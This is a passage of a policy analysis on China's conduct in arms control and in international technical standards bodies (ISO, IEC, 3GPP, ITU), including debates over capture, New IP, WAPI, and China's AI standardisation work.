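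China's arms sales to Iran show what bargaining achieved without much socialisation. In 1997 China promised to give Iran no new nuclear assistance, after the United States offered to activate a dormant nuclear cooperation agreement. American threats and rewards also stopped some sales of complete missiles, but Chinese firms went on supplying parts, machine tools and production help. Beijing had promised to observe the original 1987 guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement among supplier states, but had not accepted the annex listing the components they covered. Such vague promises were easy to get around, and Gill and Medeiros describe companies selling aggressively without technically breaking any of China's commitments. Some of these sales were government policy, and others happened because the government could not keep track of thousands of newly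 independent trading companies.

Small steps towards openness were also easy to reverse. China stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms exports to Taiwan there.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that Johnston conducted his interviews between 1996 and 2001 and that he acknowledges the secrecy surrounding Chinese security policy. Gill and Medeiros relied on interviews from the same years with some of the same ministries, so the two studies do not fully corroborate each other. Diplomats had a reason to describe the foreign ministry as the responsible party, and there is much less evidence of the army's view. Rosemary Foot points out in her review of Johnston that his book concerns individuals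 and groups inside institutions, not the socialisation of a whole state. It is better evidence about Chinese arms control diplomats in the 1990s than about China as a whole.

### The record to 2026

China was also much weaker then. It was recovering from the diplomatic isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Japanese aid mattered to it. Its conduct in the decades since shows whether the restraint lasted once it needed foreign approval less.

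China says it has kept its moratorium on nuclear testing since 1996. It has hosted monitoring stations for the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, including an infrasound station at Kunming that the treaty organisation certified in August 2025. But China has never ratified the treaty and asks the United States, which hasn't ratified it either, to go first. Sha told Heilmann that the lack of ratification hardly matters because all five powers have in practice stopped testing.

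In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied it. The head of the test-ban treaty organisation said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. Alam and Singh, who work at an Indian air-power institute, find little public evidence for the charge and note that such a test would be hard to prepare without being seen. They also report extensive new construction at the Lop Nur test site, which shows readiness to test but does not prove that China has done so.

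The lack of a detection is strong evidence against a large explosion but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. The United States counts any self-sustaining chain reaction as a breach, however small, but in 1994 it asked for a network able to detect muffled explosions down to a few kilotons or less. Inspectors could in principle settle the matter, but they have no right to visit until the treaty takes effect, and the entry-into-force rule that China fought for is one reason it has not.

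The dispute over whether China still tests matters for the argument about socialisation. If China has stopped altogether, it has followed the norm for thirty years even though it has far less test data than its rivals and would gain a lot from more. A hidden test would suggest social influence at most. Some Chinese analysts see an American return to testing, which President Trump announced in October 2025, as an opportunity to fill technical gaps with less political damage. That suggests the prospect of such damage has helped restrain China.

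China's nuclear arsenal has clearly grown. *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis, 2004) put the number of warheads China had operationally deployed at about 80, and called its deployments the most restrained of the five recognised nuclear powers. SIPRI estimated a total stockpile of at least 600 in January 2025. The two figures count different things, but the increase is large on any measure. It breaks no promise, because the test ban limits the quality of weapons but not their number. China had always declined to join talks on reducing its arsenal. Contact with arms control bodies seems to have produced little restraint except where China had signed a specific commitment.

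### Military AI

China's conduct on military AI follows a similar pattern. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, produce voluntary texts. China endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. It declined to endorse the more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but two months later it agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration, and as with the Ottawa treaty, China's refusal was less conspicuous because the United States also stayed out.

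Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, take place in Geneva under the CCW, the same convention through which China accepted limits on landmines. In 2018 China said there that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to be lethal, act without any human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have left China free to develop the systems it did want.

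China no longer presents itself as a newcomer to arms control. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) has a chapter on "leading" international security governance in emerging fields. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draw up a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments left open whether the rules would be binding, that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so China could have blocked the decision but did not. The text's definition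 of an autonomous weapon will be better evidence of China's conduct than this assent, because a text built on China's five conditions for what counts as one would restrict very little.

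## Has China captured the standards bodies it joined?

China joined arms control bodies after other states had settled most of the norms. Standards bodies, however, write new standards every year, and a company can earn money when a standard includes its technology, so a new member has both the chance and the motive to influence the results. Some critics say China has gone further and captured these bodies, meaning that it controls their output against the interests of the other members.

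Capture is easy to confuse with presence and influence. Presence means taking part, and anyone can measure it by counting members, delegates, leadership posts and proposals. A member has influence if the final text differs from what the others would have written without that member. To show influence, a researcher needs the successive drafts, the names of those who proposed each change, and the votes. Every member sends experts to gain influence, so having it is not a fault. To show capture, a researcher needs evidence that a body adopted texts over other members' objections, or at their expense, and that those members could not stop it.

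Nearly all the public data concern China's presence in standards bodies, rather than its influence over them or capture of them. Suppose an engineer from a Chinese camera company convenes a working group on how to test cameras. Her post counts as presence. If the group prefers her test to a Korean one, she has influence. If she declares a consensus while most other members still object, and the resulting test favours her company's cameras, that begins to look like capture.

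### Posts in ISO and IEC

The United States Studies Centre counted 21 Chinese secretariats and convenorships in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023. China overtook Japan, France and the United Kingdom between 2019 and 2022, and only two countries now hold more posts. In the IEC, China's secretariats rose from 6 in 2012 to 15 in 2024, which put it sixth, behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27. Nobody appears to have published comparable counts for 2025 or 2026.

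Most of the growth in China's ISO leadership posts came from convenorships. Convenors rank below secretariats but lead the drafting of standards. Chinese convenorships tripled from 75 in 2012 to 226 in 2021, while secretariats rose from 51 in 2012 to 76 in mid-2022, according to Exovera's *A New “Great Game”?* (2022). The US Congress ordered the study, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, commissioned it from Exovera, which belongs to an American defence contractor.

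Even after this rise, China holds a modest share of the posts. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, held 84 per cent of ISO's secretariats and convenorships in 2023, about 13 percentage points less than in 1998. Non-OECD countries other than China held 4.5 per cent, which leaves 11 to 12 per cent for China. In the IEC, OECD members have held more than 90 per cent of secretariats throughout the past decade.

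The United States Studies Centre also compared each country's posts with its patents in force and its articles in science and engineering journals, two rough measures of technical output. Countries with more patents and articles generally hold more posts. China has fewer posts than either measure would predict, while several European countries, above all Germany, have more. The Centre warns that Chinese subsidies may inflate China's counts of both. The comparison is still evidence against the claim that China's share of posts is out of proportion to its economy. It can't rule out capture of a particular committee, because a country with few posts overall may hold the ones that matter most to it.

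For AI, the committees on digital technology matter more than the total. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), published by the DiploFoundation and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, identified 100 ISO committees that deal with digital technology in some way. In November 2021, China was a participating member of all 100 but ran the secretariat of only 7, compared with 24 for the United States, 16 for Germany and 14 for Japan. It ran none of the 22 subcommittees of the joint committee that includes SC 42, the AI committee.

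A country can still shape a subject from below that level, as China did with smart cities, which use sensors and data to run their services. In 2013 China proposed that the joint committee study the subject. The committee agreed and appointed a convenor and a secretary from a Chinese standards institute. Two years later, at a meeting in Beijing, it voted to replace the study group with a permanent working group. Every convenor and secretary of that group up to 2022 was Chinese. Exovera calls this perhaps the most successful example of China's general approach, which is to propose a new subject, lead the first study of it and then stay in charge.

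The smart cities case is good evidence of influence over an agenda but not of capture, since the other members voted to create the group and could have put forward their own candidates. The approach could work in AI too, because much of the field is new and whoever writes the first vocabulary or framework shapes the documents that follow. Exovera reports that Chinese participants wrote a 2018 reference architecture for the internet of things, a general plan of how connected devices fit together, even though China held no formal leadership post in the relevant working groups.

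Exovera nevertheless found that the vast majority of industry experts and other participants considered the rules of ISO and IEC strong enough to stop any single country from dominating them. Participants have some interest in defending a system they helped build, but American companies would also be among the first to lose if China captured it. Exovera was working for the American government and had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

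### What Chinese subsidies do to the numbers

The Chinese state rewards participation in ways that make the counts harder to interpret. According to Exovera, the Standardization Administration of China uses reporting forms to collect the number of ISO and IEC chairs held, international standards led, votes cast and people sent to meetings. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan, then less than $5,000, to an organisation that helped write an international standard. The state also gives prizes for standards work, with special consideration for people who have held posts in ISO, IEC or ITU.

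A company that is paid for each standard has a reason to submit more proposals and to split one proposal into several. Exovera found signs that government bodies encourage this. It also reports complaints from standards experts that Chinese representatives submit many weak proposals, some of which are not technical or do not address a real problem. If officials are collecting posts and proposals partly to meet their own targets, high counts of either may reflect the reward scheme more than China's success in changing standards.

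*Geopolitics of digital standards*, which draws on interviews with participants, partly supports the complaint but is less severe. Some interviewees said that Chinese proposals had improved with training and that calling most of them trivial was unfair. Other countries also submit poor proposals, but their delegates reportedly find it easier to drop one after others point out its flaws. This difference is consistent with a system in which Chinese delegates have to report their proposal numbers at home.

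Subsidies don't prove capture either. They can help a company attend meetings it could not otherwise afford, and Western governments have begun to offer their own incentives. The effect of subsidies depends on how easily a body turns a large number of proposals into standards.

### Proposals in 3GPP

The companies in 3GPP, which sets mobile-network standards, have large sums at stake. PYMNTS (2024) reported that six of them, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE, made 54 per cent of the written contributions from 2016 to October 2023, although they are about 1 per cent of the members. Two of the six, Huawei and ZTE, are Chinese. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in both submitted and approved contributions on 5G, according to IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023).

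*Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization* (Schott and Schaefer, 2023) provides the best test of whether Chinese proposals do unusually well. It uses binary logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a contribution to 3GPP being accepted vary with the contributor's country of origin, experience and choice of partners, considered together. Contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established companies in industrialised countries.

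More experienced organisations tended to be more successful, and this association was about as strong for Chinese organisations as for others. Schott and Schaefer conclude that Chinese latecomers may therefore never catch up if they gain experience only as fast as their competitors. Collaboration may help them catch up, since Chinese organisations gained more from working with partners in established regions than those partners did. However, the regression shows associations, not causes, and a strong proposal may attract good partners in the first place. Schott and Schaefer call for further work on why collaboration helps.

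The result suggests that Chinese companies do not control 3GPP, but it does not show that they are weak, because a company with a low success rate can still get many proposals through if it submits enough of them. The gap may also be closing. In another study of 3GPP, Schott and colleagues found that Chinese firms collaborated more after the industry moved from 3G to 4G, especially with partners in the Asia-Pacific, and that this narrowed the gap. Schott and colleagues suggest that a new generation of technology gives late entrants an opportunity.

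Acceptance is an imperfect measure of influence. Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership* (2022) explains that working groups seldom accept or reject a whole document. They agree on a core concept and refine it over many meetings, so an influential document may never receive formal approval. Qualcomm has a commercial interest in this argument because it submits fewer documents than some rivals and earns a lot from its patents. But patent counts have a similar problem. SESEC reported that Huawei had applied for the most patents essential to 5G but ranked fifth on a measure of patent impact, behind Ericsson, Samsung, Qualcomm and Nokia.

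Leadership posts in 3GPP can support either side of the argument. In April 2021 people from Chinese companies were chairs or vice-chairs of 13 of its 15 working groups, according to Pollock and Taylor's *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*. That figure can overstate Chinese dominance because it includes every group with at least one officer from a Chinese company. 3GPP's rules normally require a group's chair and vice-chairs to come from different regions and companies, which spreads the officers of any large region across many groups.

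*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2023) used a more demanding measure. It compared the Chinese share of working group chairs with the Chinese share of meeting attendees in three industry-led bodies: 3GPP, the group behind Wi-Fi, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols. In all three, the Chinese share of chairs was well below the Chinese share of attendees, and most attendees were still Western. Huawei was an exception among Chinese companies. Like other large companies, including Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm, it had more chairs than its attendance would suggest.

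### Why ITU is the exception

Chinese companies are far more prominent in ITU-T, the arm of the International Telecommunication Union that writes telecommunication standards. For *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, Klotz (2023) used ITU's website to collect 50,661 written contributions that governments, companies and other members made to ITU-T study groups between 2000 and September 2022. After removing those without a clear author and merging different spellings of the same name, he had 49,076 contributions from 807 organisations and governments. He assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters.

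Chinese organisations made about 4 per cent of contributions in 2002, 31 per cent in 2010 and 55 per cent in 2021. Over the whole period they made 16,952 contributions, or 35 per cent of the total, compared with 12 per cent for South Korea and 9 per cent for the United States. Five companies (Huawei, ZTE, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom) made almost a quarter of all contributions.

Exovera did its own count and got 53 per cent for China in 2021, so the figure is probably sound. Its data suggest that China's share grew mainly because Chinese companies wrote more. China's contributions rose from 448 in 2012 to 1,055 in 2021, while the percentages imply that everyone else's fell from roughly 1,100 to 920.

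A large share of the documents shows only that a country takes part. A contribution may be a complete draft standard, or just a comment or a corrected definition. Few people accuse South Korea of capturing ITU, though its 15 contributors submitted nearly 400 documents each, compared with about 217 for each of China's 78.

China also gained many posts. *Geopolitics of digital standards* compared two of ITU's study periods, which each last several years. In 2001–2004, China had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs (the experts who lead work on a particular question), while the United States had 22 chairs and vice-chairs and 60 rapporteurs. By 2021, China had 25 chairs and vice-chairs and 89 rapporteurs, while the United States had 5 and 16.

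China has high numbers in ITU's working-level roles, where a group can have many people doing the same job. Exovera calls these roles "non-competitive" because one member can take them without keeping another out. For study group leadership, ITU limits how long anyone may serve as chair, prefers candidates from members with few chairs when qualifications are equal, and allows each region at most three vice-chairs per group. China chaired two of the 11 study groups in the period that ended in 2022 and one in the next, no more than other active countries.

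Exovera then tracked 2,766 work items, ITU's term for projects to write a standard or report, between 2017 and 2022. Chinese organisations were listed as supporters of 646, about 23 per cent. Exovera also gives a higher figure of over 65 per cent, but only among projects that listed any supporters, and nearly two thirds listed none. Only two of the 2,766 ended with the status "not approved", and neither had Chinese sponsorship. Exovera infers that a country can increase its number of ITU standards just by joining more projects.

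This is the best statistical evidence for the critics, but it may miss some failed proposals. ITU also lists projects as discontinued or carried over, so a proposal can fail without a recorded refusal. Others may fail before they become projects.

### Which rules make a body hard to capture?

ISO and ITU both give countries equal votes regardless of their size or technical contribution, so voting power does not explain the contrast between them. Baron and Kanevskaia warn that equal voting invites a strong member to lobby weaker ones and pack the vote, which is a risk in either organisation. The two bodies differ more in their rules for starting work, the supply of posts and the presence of competitors.

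| | ISO and IEC | 3GPP | ITU-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | National members | Member companies | Governments, companies and other members |
| What a proposal needs | A committee vote, and experts promised by four or five national members | Consensus, or a vote if that fails | Consensus; most projects list no supporting member |
| Who decides on the text | National members, with one vote each | Member companies | Members, mostly by consensus; only states on texts with policy consequences |
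| How members fill posts | Competition for a limited number | Secret ballot if there is more than one candidate, with 71 per cent needed to win | Limits on chairs and vice-chairs; many working-level roles open to all |
| Whether rivals attend | Yes; OECD members hold most posts | Yes; Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung are all very active | Often not; the United States makes about a tenth of contributions |

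A Chinese company needs the backing of China's national body and several other countries before ISO starts work on its proposal, but it can send a contribution straight to an ITU study group. The other members then have to do the work of reading it and objecting.

That cost matters because many likely objectors are Western companies, which prefer bodies such as 3GPP and the IETF, where governments have less say than at ITU. Pollock and Taylor add that many companies cut spending on standards work after the 2008 financial crisis. Chinese companies found room at ITU partly because others had left. Baron and Kanevskaia think the two trends probably reinforced each other, with Western companies losing interest as ITU became less useful to them and newcomers taking their places.

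According to the United States Studies Centre, American submissions to the NIST study complained that study groups received dozens of poor proposals and warned that companies might leave as a result. If they did, even fewer people would be there to object to the next proposal.

There are too few organisations to compare to tell how much each rule helps prevent capture. A strict threshold might do little in a body that rivals had abandoned, and a loose one may be harmless if enough competent people attend. 3GPP's record suggests that attendance matters a lot. Companies there can submit as many documents as they like, and Huawei submits many, but it faces well-funded competitors in every important group.

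ITU's smaller role in Western markets limits what a company can gain there, but Baron and Kanevskaia note that countries in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as regulatory policy. A standard that Western companies ignore may therefore still determine which equipment a ministry in those regions buys.

### New IP and facial recognition

In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group to consider New IP, a new system of protocols for future networks. Protocols are the rules computers use to exchange data, and the Internet Protocol (IP) directs data across the internet. The sponsors argued that existing networks would not meet future needs for performance and security, and they wanted ITU to take responsibility for a "top-down design".

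The New IP proposal was never a finished standard. Huawei's documents described variable-length addresses, packets that could carry instructions for the equipment along their route, and many separate networks joined by gateways. A "shut-off protocol" would let a network under attack send the source network a request to stop the traffic. Huawei said the protocol was a defence against attacks that flood a network with traffic, and that New IP had nothing to do with internet governance.

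Many engineers and governments objected that New IP would be incompatible with existing equipment and would duplicate work under way in other bodies. They also said its backers had not shown that solving the problems it listed required replacing the current protocols. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, warned that equipment along the route could identify exactly which user was doing what. Pollock and Taylor describe the result as an architecture built for surveillance. *Geopolitics of digital standards* treats surveillance more as an assumed purpose than a proven one, partly because the proposal was so vague.

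Critics also disputed the choice of forum. They wanted the IETF to handle internet protocols because engineers there develop them piece by piece. Huawei had presented parts of New IP at IETF meetings in 2019 and 2020, without success. *Geopolitics of digital standards* reports that, according to participants, the IETF might have taken up some elements, but the sponsors would discuss only the whole design.

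The sponsors dropped the name New IP and brought related ideas to two ITU study groups as four proposed questions for the next study period. The groups could not agree to approve the questions or to continue discussing them, so New IP failed in the body where China was strongest. Pollock and Taylor warned that the ideas might return under other names, and cited reports of Chinese trials involving more than 40 universities. China can build such a network at home without the ITU's approval, but it did not obtain an international standard for it.

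Despite its many contributions and posts, China could not override determined opposition to New IP. Exovera's statistics record no refusal of a Chinese-sponsored work item during these years, but they omit this failure because the study groups stopped New IP while choosing questions, before it could become an ordinary project.

But New IP was far from typical. It would have affected the whole internet, and it drew attention from governments, technical organisations and journalists who do not normally follow study groups. Narrow specifications get much less scrutiny. *Geopolitics of digital standards* cites Non-IP Networking, a rival design that went to a European standards body and drew hardly any attention, although it too would be incompatible with the present internet.

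In the other contested case, Chinese participants proposed ITU standards for facial recognition in video surveillance. The worry was more about human rights than the internet's structure, since governments that adopt ITU standards as policy might buy surveillance systems built to a Chinese design. Baron and Kanevskaia list China's leading role in facial recognition standards among the reasons for Western unease.

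The outcome of the facial recognition proposal is much harder to trace than that of New IP, whose opponents argued against it publicly. ITU publishes its approved Recommendations without the names of the editors and supporting members, and only its members can see the drafts. Even a published Recommendation on facial recognition would not show how much of the sponsors' text survived or whether other members objected. The case therefore shows that Chinese companies tried to set rules for a sensitive technology, but not that they imposed those rules on anyone.

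### The case for alarm and the case against

Some of the critics' evidence comes from insiders. Long-serving ITU participants told Pollock and Taylor, on condition of anonymity, that Chinese representatives bombard working groups with submissions, and that some get through by volume alone, despite others' reservations. Other insiders described scores of documents arriving shortly before a meeting, and requests for new work being resubmitted after other members had rejected them. A delegate from a small country cannot read everything in time, and under a consensus rule a member who has not read a text is unlikely to object to it.

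If that account is right, China has sometimes got standards passed because others were too tired or too few to resist. That would be closer to capture than holding many posts is. But the witnesses are anonymous, and Pollock and Taylor do not identify any standards that passed this way, so nobody can check how often it happened or whether those standards did any harm.

The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, adds that China sends the largest delegations to ITU study groups. It also criticises Houlin Zhao, the Chinese engineer who led ITU from 2015 to 2022, for endorsing China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and employing more Chinese staff. The head of an agency can favour a country in these ways without writing any standards. In September 2022 member states elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed Zhao, with 139 votes to 25 for a Russian candidate.

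A more serious charge is that Chinese delegates vote together. ITIF (2021), a Washington technology policy think tank, describes the accusation that delegates back their government's preferred outcome, even over a technically better one, because they expect punishment if they refuse. In 3GPP this would undermine the design, which relies on companies competing. In ISO and ITU, countries are supposed to take national positions, so Chinese delegates voting together would be less remarkable, though that would not excuse pressure on other countries.

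Those who consider the alarm overblown reply that coalitions are common in these bodies. *Geopolitics of digital standards* points out that EU countries often act together and that Americans once made much the same complaint about European bloc voting. Its interviewees also said that Chinese delegates rarely block other members' proposals. This is useful evidence against capture, because a country that controlled a body would be expected to block proposals that harmed its companies as well as promote its own.

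Even if a poor standard passes, companies outside the standards body can still decline to use it. This check is weaker where a government makes the standard compulsory. It is weaker still for safety standards, because a buyer soon notices if two phones fail to connect but may not notice for years that a test for dangerous behaviour was too easy.

On present evidence, China is unlikely to have captured ISO or IEC as a whole, and Chinese companies are powerful competitors in 3GPP but do not control it. The answer is less clear for ITU-T. China clearly influences its agenda and perhaps controls some neglected groups, but the defeat of New IP shows that this control is not general. The choice of forum therefore matters for AI safety, because China would find it harder to push a weak text on its own through an ISO committee full of competitors than through an ITU group that few of them attend.

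### What closed records hide

Neither ISO nor ITU publishes records of the votes or discussions behind a standard. ISO does not say which country's experts wrote a text, even to someone who buys it. ITU reveals more about work in progress, but outsiders can see little beyond the title, date and source of most contributions. For example, the website of ITU (2022) lists *On membership engagement in ITU-T*, a joint paper from six Chinese companies, including Huawei, ZTE and the three large telephone operators, but only members can read it.

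Exovera tried to fill the gaps by matching project records with web pages and media reports. It identified Chinese authors of some important standards this way, but it had no complete list to compare them with. The subsidies and prizes also give Chinese organisations a reason to publicise their part in an international standard, so this kind of search may find Chinese authors more easily than others.

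Outsiders cannot see the voting records, so they cannot establish whether Chinese companies vote as a bloc, or whether smaller states that depend on Chinese loans or equipment vote with China more often than their own interests would suggest. They also lack the drafts needed to measure how much of a Chinese proposal reached the final text, or how often a chair declared a consensus over sustained objections. The same secrecy makes it equally hard to find out whether European or American companies have captured a committee.

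Unlike the public, Western governments and companies with seats in ITU can read its working documents, and they could compare successive drafts of the standards that worry them most. They cannot do this for groups they ignore until after the text has passed.

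## Did taking part in standards bodies change how China makes standards?

An international standard has little effect in China until someone there adopts it or copies from it. If membership of ISO and IEC has changed how China makes standards, the change should be visible in who drafts Chinese standards and how much of their text comes from international ones.

### Who writes the standards

Foreign ideas are most likely to enter Chinese standards through the Chinese committees that mirror those of ISO and IEC, because the same people may work on both the international and the Chinese texts. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, counts about 870 of these mirror committees. They read the international drafts, collect comments from Chinese experts and decide how China will vote. Western countries have mirror committees too. The Standardization Administration of China is the country's member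 of ISO and IEC, and it also oversees the domestic system and approves projects. Technical committees of officials, researchers and company experts draft the standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) represents China in ITU.

Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, found that research institutes and private companies had drafted all the national AI standards then in force. But the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), hosts the standards committees' secretariats. Zhu calls the system state-guided but enterprise-led.

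China was already basing standards on international ones before it joined the WTO in December 2001. *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a World Bank background paper by Gong and Zhang, reports that China had 19,744 national standards by that year and had based 8,621 of them on international standards. WTO membership legally required a practice China already followed when it needed foreign technology. That requirement was tested more severely when China had a technology of its own.

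### The fight over WAPI

In May 2003 China issued two security standards for wireless networks, built on a Chinese encryption method called WAPI. They were to become compulsory that December, although most of the world used Wi-Fi. According to a timeline presented at ANSI, the American standards institute, China then delayed the deadline to June 2004 and named the Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers would have to work with. American chipmakers feared having to show these companies their designs. The Consortium Standards Bulletin reported that Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each announced they would stop selling affected products in China. Three members of the US cabinet also wrote jointly to Beijing.

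In April 2004 China gave way and, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise WAPI after hearing from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption. American pressure therefore helped send the dispute to ISO and IEC.

ISO rejected WAPI, China's security standard for Wi-Fi. A working group first declined to discuss it alongside the rival standard, 802.11i, and the Chinese side blamed "international monopoly forces", China Daily (2005) reported. China then submitted a revised WAPI to a fast-track ballot. InformationWeek reported that 22 per cent of the voting members supported it, against 86 per cent for 802.11i. Some objected that China had developed WAPI in relative secrecy and had not disclosed its security algorithms. At a later meeting in Prague, a Chinese delegate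 argued that ISO's rules required the rejection to be withdrawn. *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)* reports that the delegation walked out before the meeting ended.

China continued to promote WAPI at home after the vote. Foreign manufacturers had to disable Wi-Fi in the phones they sold there, which IT World Canada's *China pushes WAPI in mobile phones* attributed partly to official support for WAPI. MIIT later allowed Wi-Fi on handsets that also included WAPI. In an article published by China's patent office, CNIPA, an engineer at the company behind WAPI defended it on security grounds, asking what would happen to a foreign standard in a political dispute. In 2012 MIIT informally announced that equipment for China's 4G networks could use only Chinese encryption algorithms, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE.

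China had learned to take its case to ISO and argue from the rules, but it did not accept ISO's decision. It stopped excluding the international standard but still required its own as well.

### The 2017 law

China revised its Standardization Law in 2017, and the changes took effect in January 2018. The revised law gave legal status to association standards, which are voluntary and which industry associations and company alliances can write without government approval. It also ended mandatory standards set by ministries and local governments, so that only national standards could be mandatory. By 2019 the government had cut the number of mandatory national standards by about 41 per cent, to 2,111.

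Gong and Zhang calculate that association standards rose from 6 per cent of Chinese standards in 2018 to almost 28 per cent in 2023, excluding those that companies write for themselves. The share of national standards fell from 26 to 17 per cent. Foreign-owned companies supplied 400 new technical committee members in 2023, or 5.4 per cent of that year's total.

These changes brought China closer to American and European practice, and Gong and Zhang say China had studied the EU's system. But the main motive seems to have been domestic. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) point out in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that no government has enough technical staff to write all the standards a modern economy needs. Ministries and local standards offices resisted the reforms because they stood to lose power. Sheehan and colleagues conclude that industry's larger role strengthens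 a state-centred system rather than replacing it.

Market and state roles also overlap in practice. Chinese companies including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are leading work on a national standard for assessing how well firms use AI. It builds on an association standard from the national AI committee, whose secretariat is in a ministry's institute.

### What does 85 per cent measure?

In October 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an outline for standards policy containing a target that has been read in opposite ways. SESEC's English translation, *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), gives the target as a "conversion rate of international standards into domestic standards" of more than 85 per cent by 2025. Global Times instead reported that China would turn 85 per cent of its national standards into international ones. Sheehan and colleagues took the target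 to mean aligning 85 per cent of domestic standards with international ones, and warned that other countries might suspect China of planning to export its own standards.

The text supports adoption. A second translation, by the American research centre CSET, also refers to the conversion rate of international standards. Chinese statisticians' established definition of that rate is the number of international standards that China has converted divided by the number it has judged suitable for conversion. The rate rose from 38 per cent around 2001 to 75 per cent in 2021 and 82 per cent in 2023. Cheng (2026) reported in *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* that it had reached 88.9 per cent by the end of 2025.

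The adoption rate's weakness is that its denominator includes only the international standards China judges suitable. Suppose a field has 1,000 international standards and Chinese reviewers judge 500 of them suitable. If China adopts 445 of those, its rate is 89 per cent, though it has adopted fewer than half of the standards in the field. A standard whose development Chinese experts led also counts the same as one written in Germany.

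While adopting international standards, China also pursues the separate aim of exporting its own. According to the Chinese outlet Huanqiu, from 2021 to 2025 China converted 4,210 international standards into national ones, proposed 880 international standards and led the writing of 532, so it still adopts about eight for every one it leads.

The Measures for Adopting International Standards, in force since June 2025, encourage identical adoption, which allows only editorial changes. They give priority to standards on terminology, symbols, classification and general test methods. Officials must also check whether an international standard complies with Chinese law, fits industrial policy and suits the country's "cultural traditions". A committee may modify the text for reasons such as national security or public health, but it must list and explain the differences.

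### Artificial intelligence

SAC/TC28/SC42 is the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. In July 2025 it had 602 member companies, and 106 of its experts were registered with SC 42. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) credits the Chinese committee's international working group with adopting two key SC 42 standards, one on AI terminology and one on how organisations manage their AI systems. At the time, China's AI framework included 83 national standards.

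The working group's count of two adoptions looks low beside the official claim, cited by Gong and Zhang, that the conversion rate in fields such as AI had passed 90 per cent. Both figures could be right if reviewers judged few AI standards suitable for adoption, or if the working group counted only its most important adoptions. Either way, a high conversion rate is poor evidence that Chinese AI standards match international ones.

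China more often borrows from international standards without adopting them. GB/T 46347, a national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk, came out in October 2025. Its description of the risk management process comes from an ISO/IEC standard, but its risk grades and the method for calculating them are original. It counts as neither an identical nor a modified adoption.

The clearest case is a proposed Chinese national standard on the risks of generative AI, because Chinese experts are also leading the international text. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the proposal's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the ISO/IEC document and used its framework for the Chinese draft. When formal adoption came up, an Alibaba Cloud expert replied that the international specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable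 in China and that even a modified adoption would require changes that were too large. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard first to give the domestic industry an early advantage.

The episode shows that China can lead work on an international standard without committing to use it. This need not be bad faith, because an international text is a compromise among many legal systems, and European bodies have also had trouble fitting ISO's AI standards to EU law.

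By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents, on subjects such as data quality, the controllability of automated AI systems and how to measure classifier performance. They were leading five more, including the one on generative AI. Most of these deal with description and measurement. The committee also wants other countries to adopt its AI benchmarks, including a framework for evaluating artificial general intelligence.

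The committee's stated aims are largely commercial. SESEC reports that it plans closer ties with foreign standards bodies to give Chinese products more exposure and opportunities. A CESI official told the December meeting that China was moving from an "open-loop" AI ecosystem, dependent on foreign chips, models and test methods, to a "closed-loop" one that supplies its own. If domestic test methods replace foreign ones, China will have less need to adopt international standards for testing, even if its experts are active in writing them.

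### Norms, commerce or trade law?

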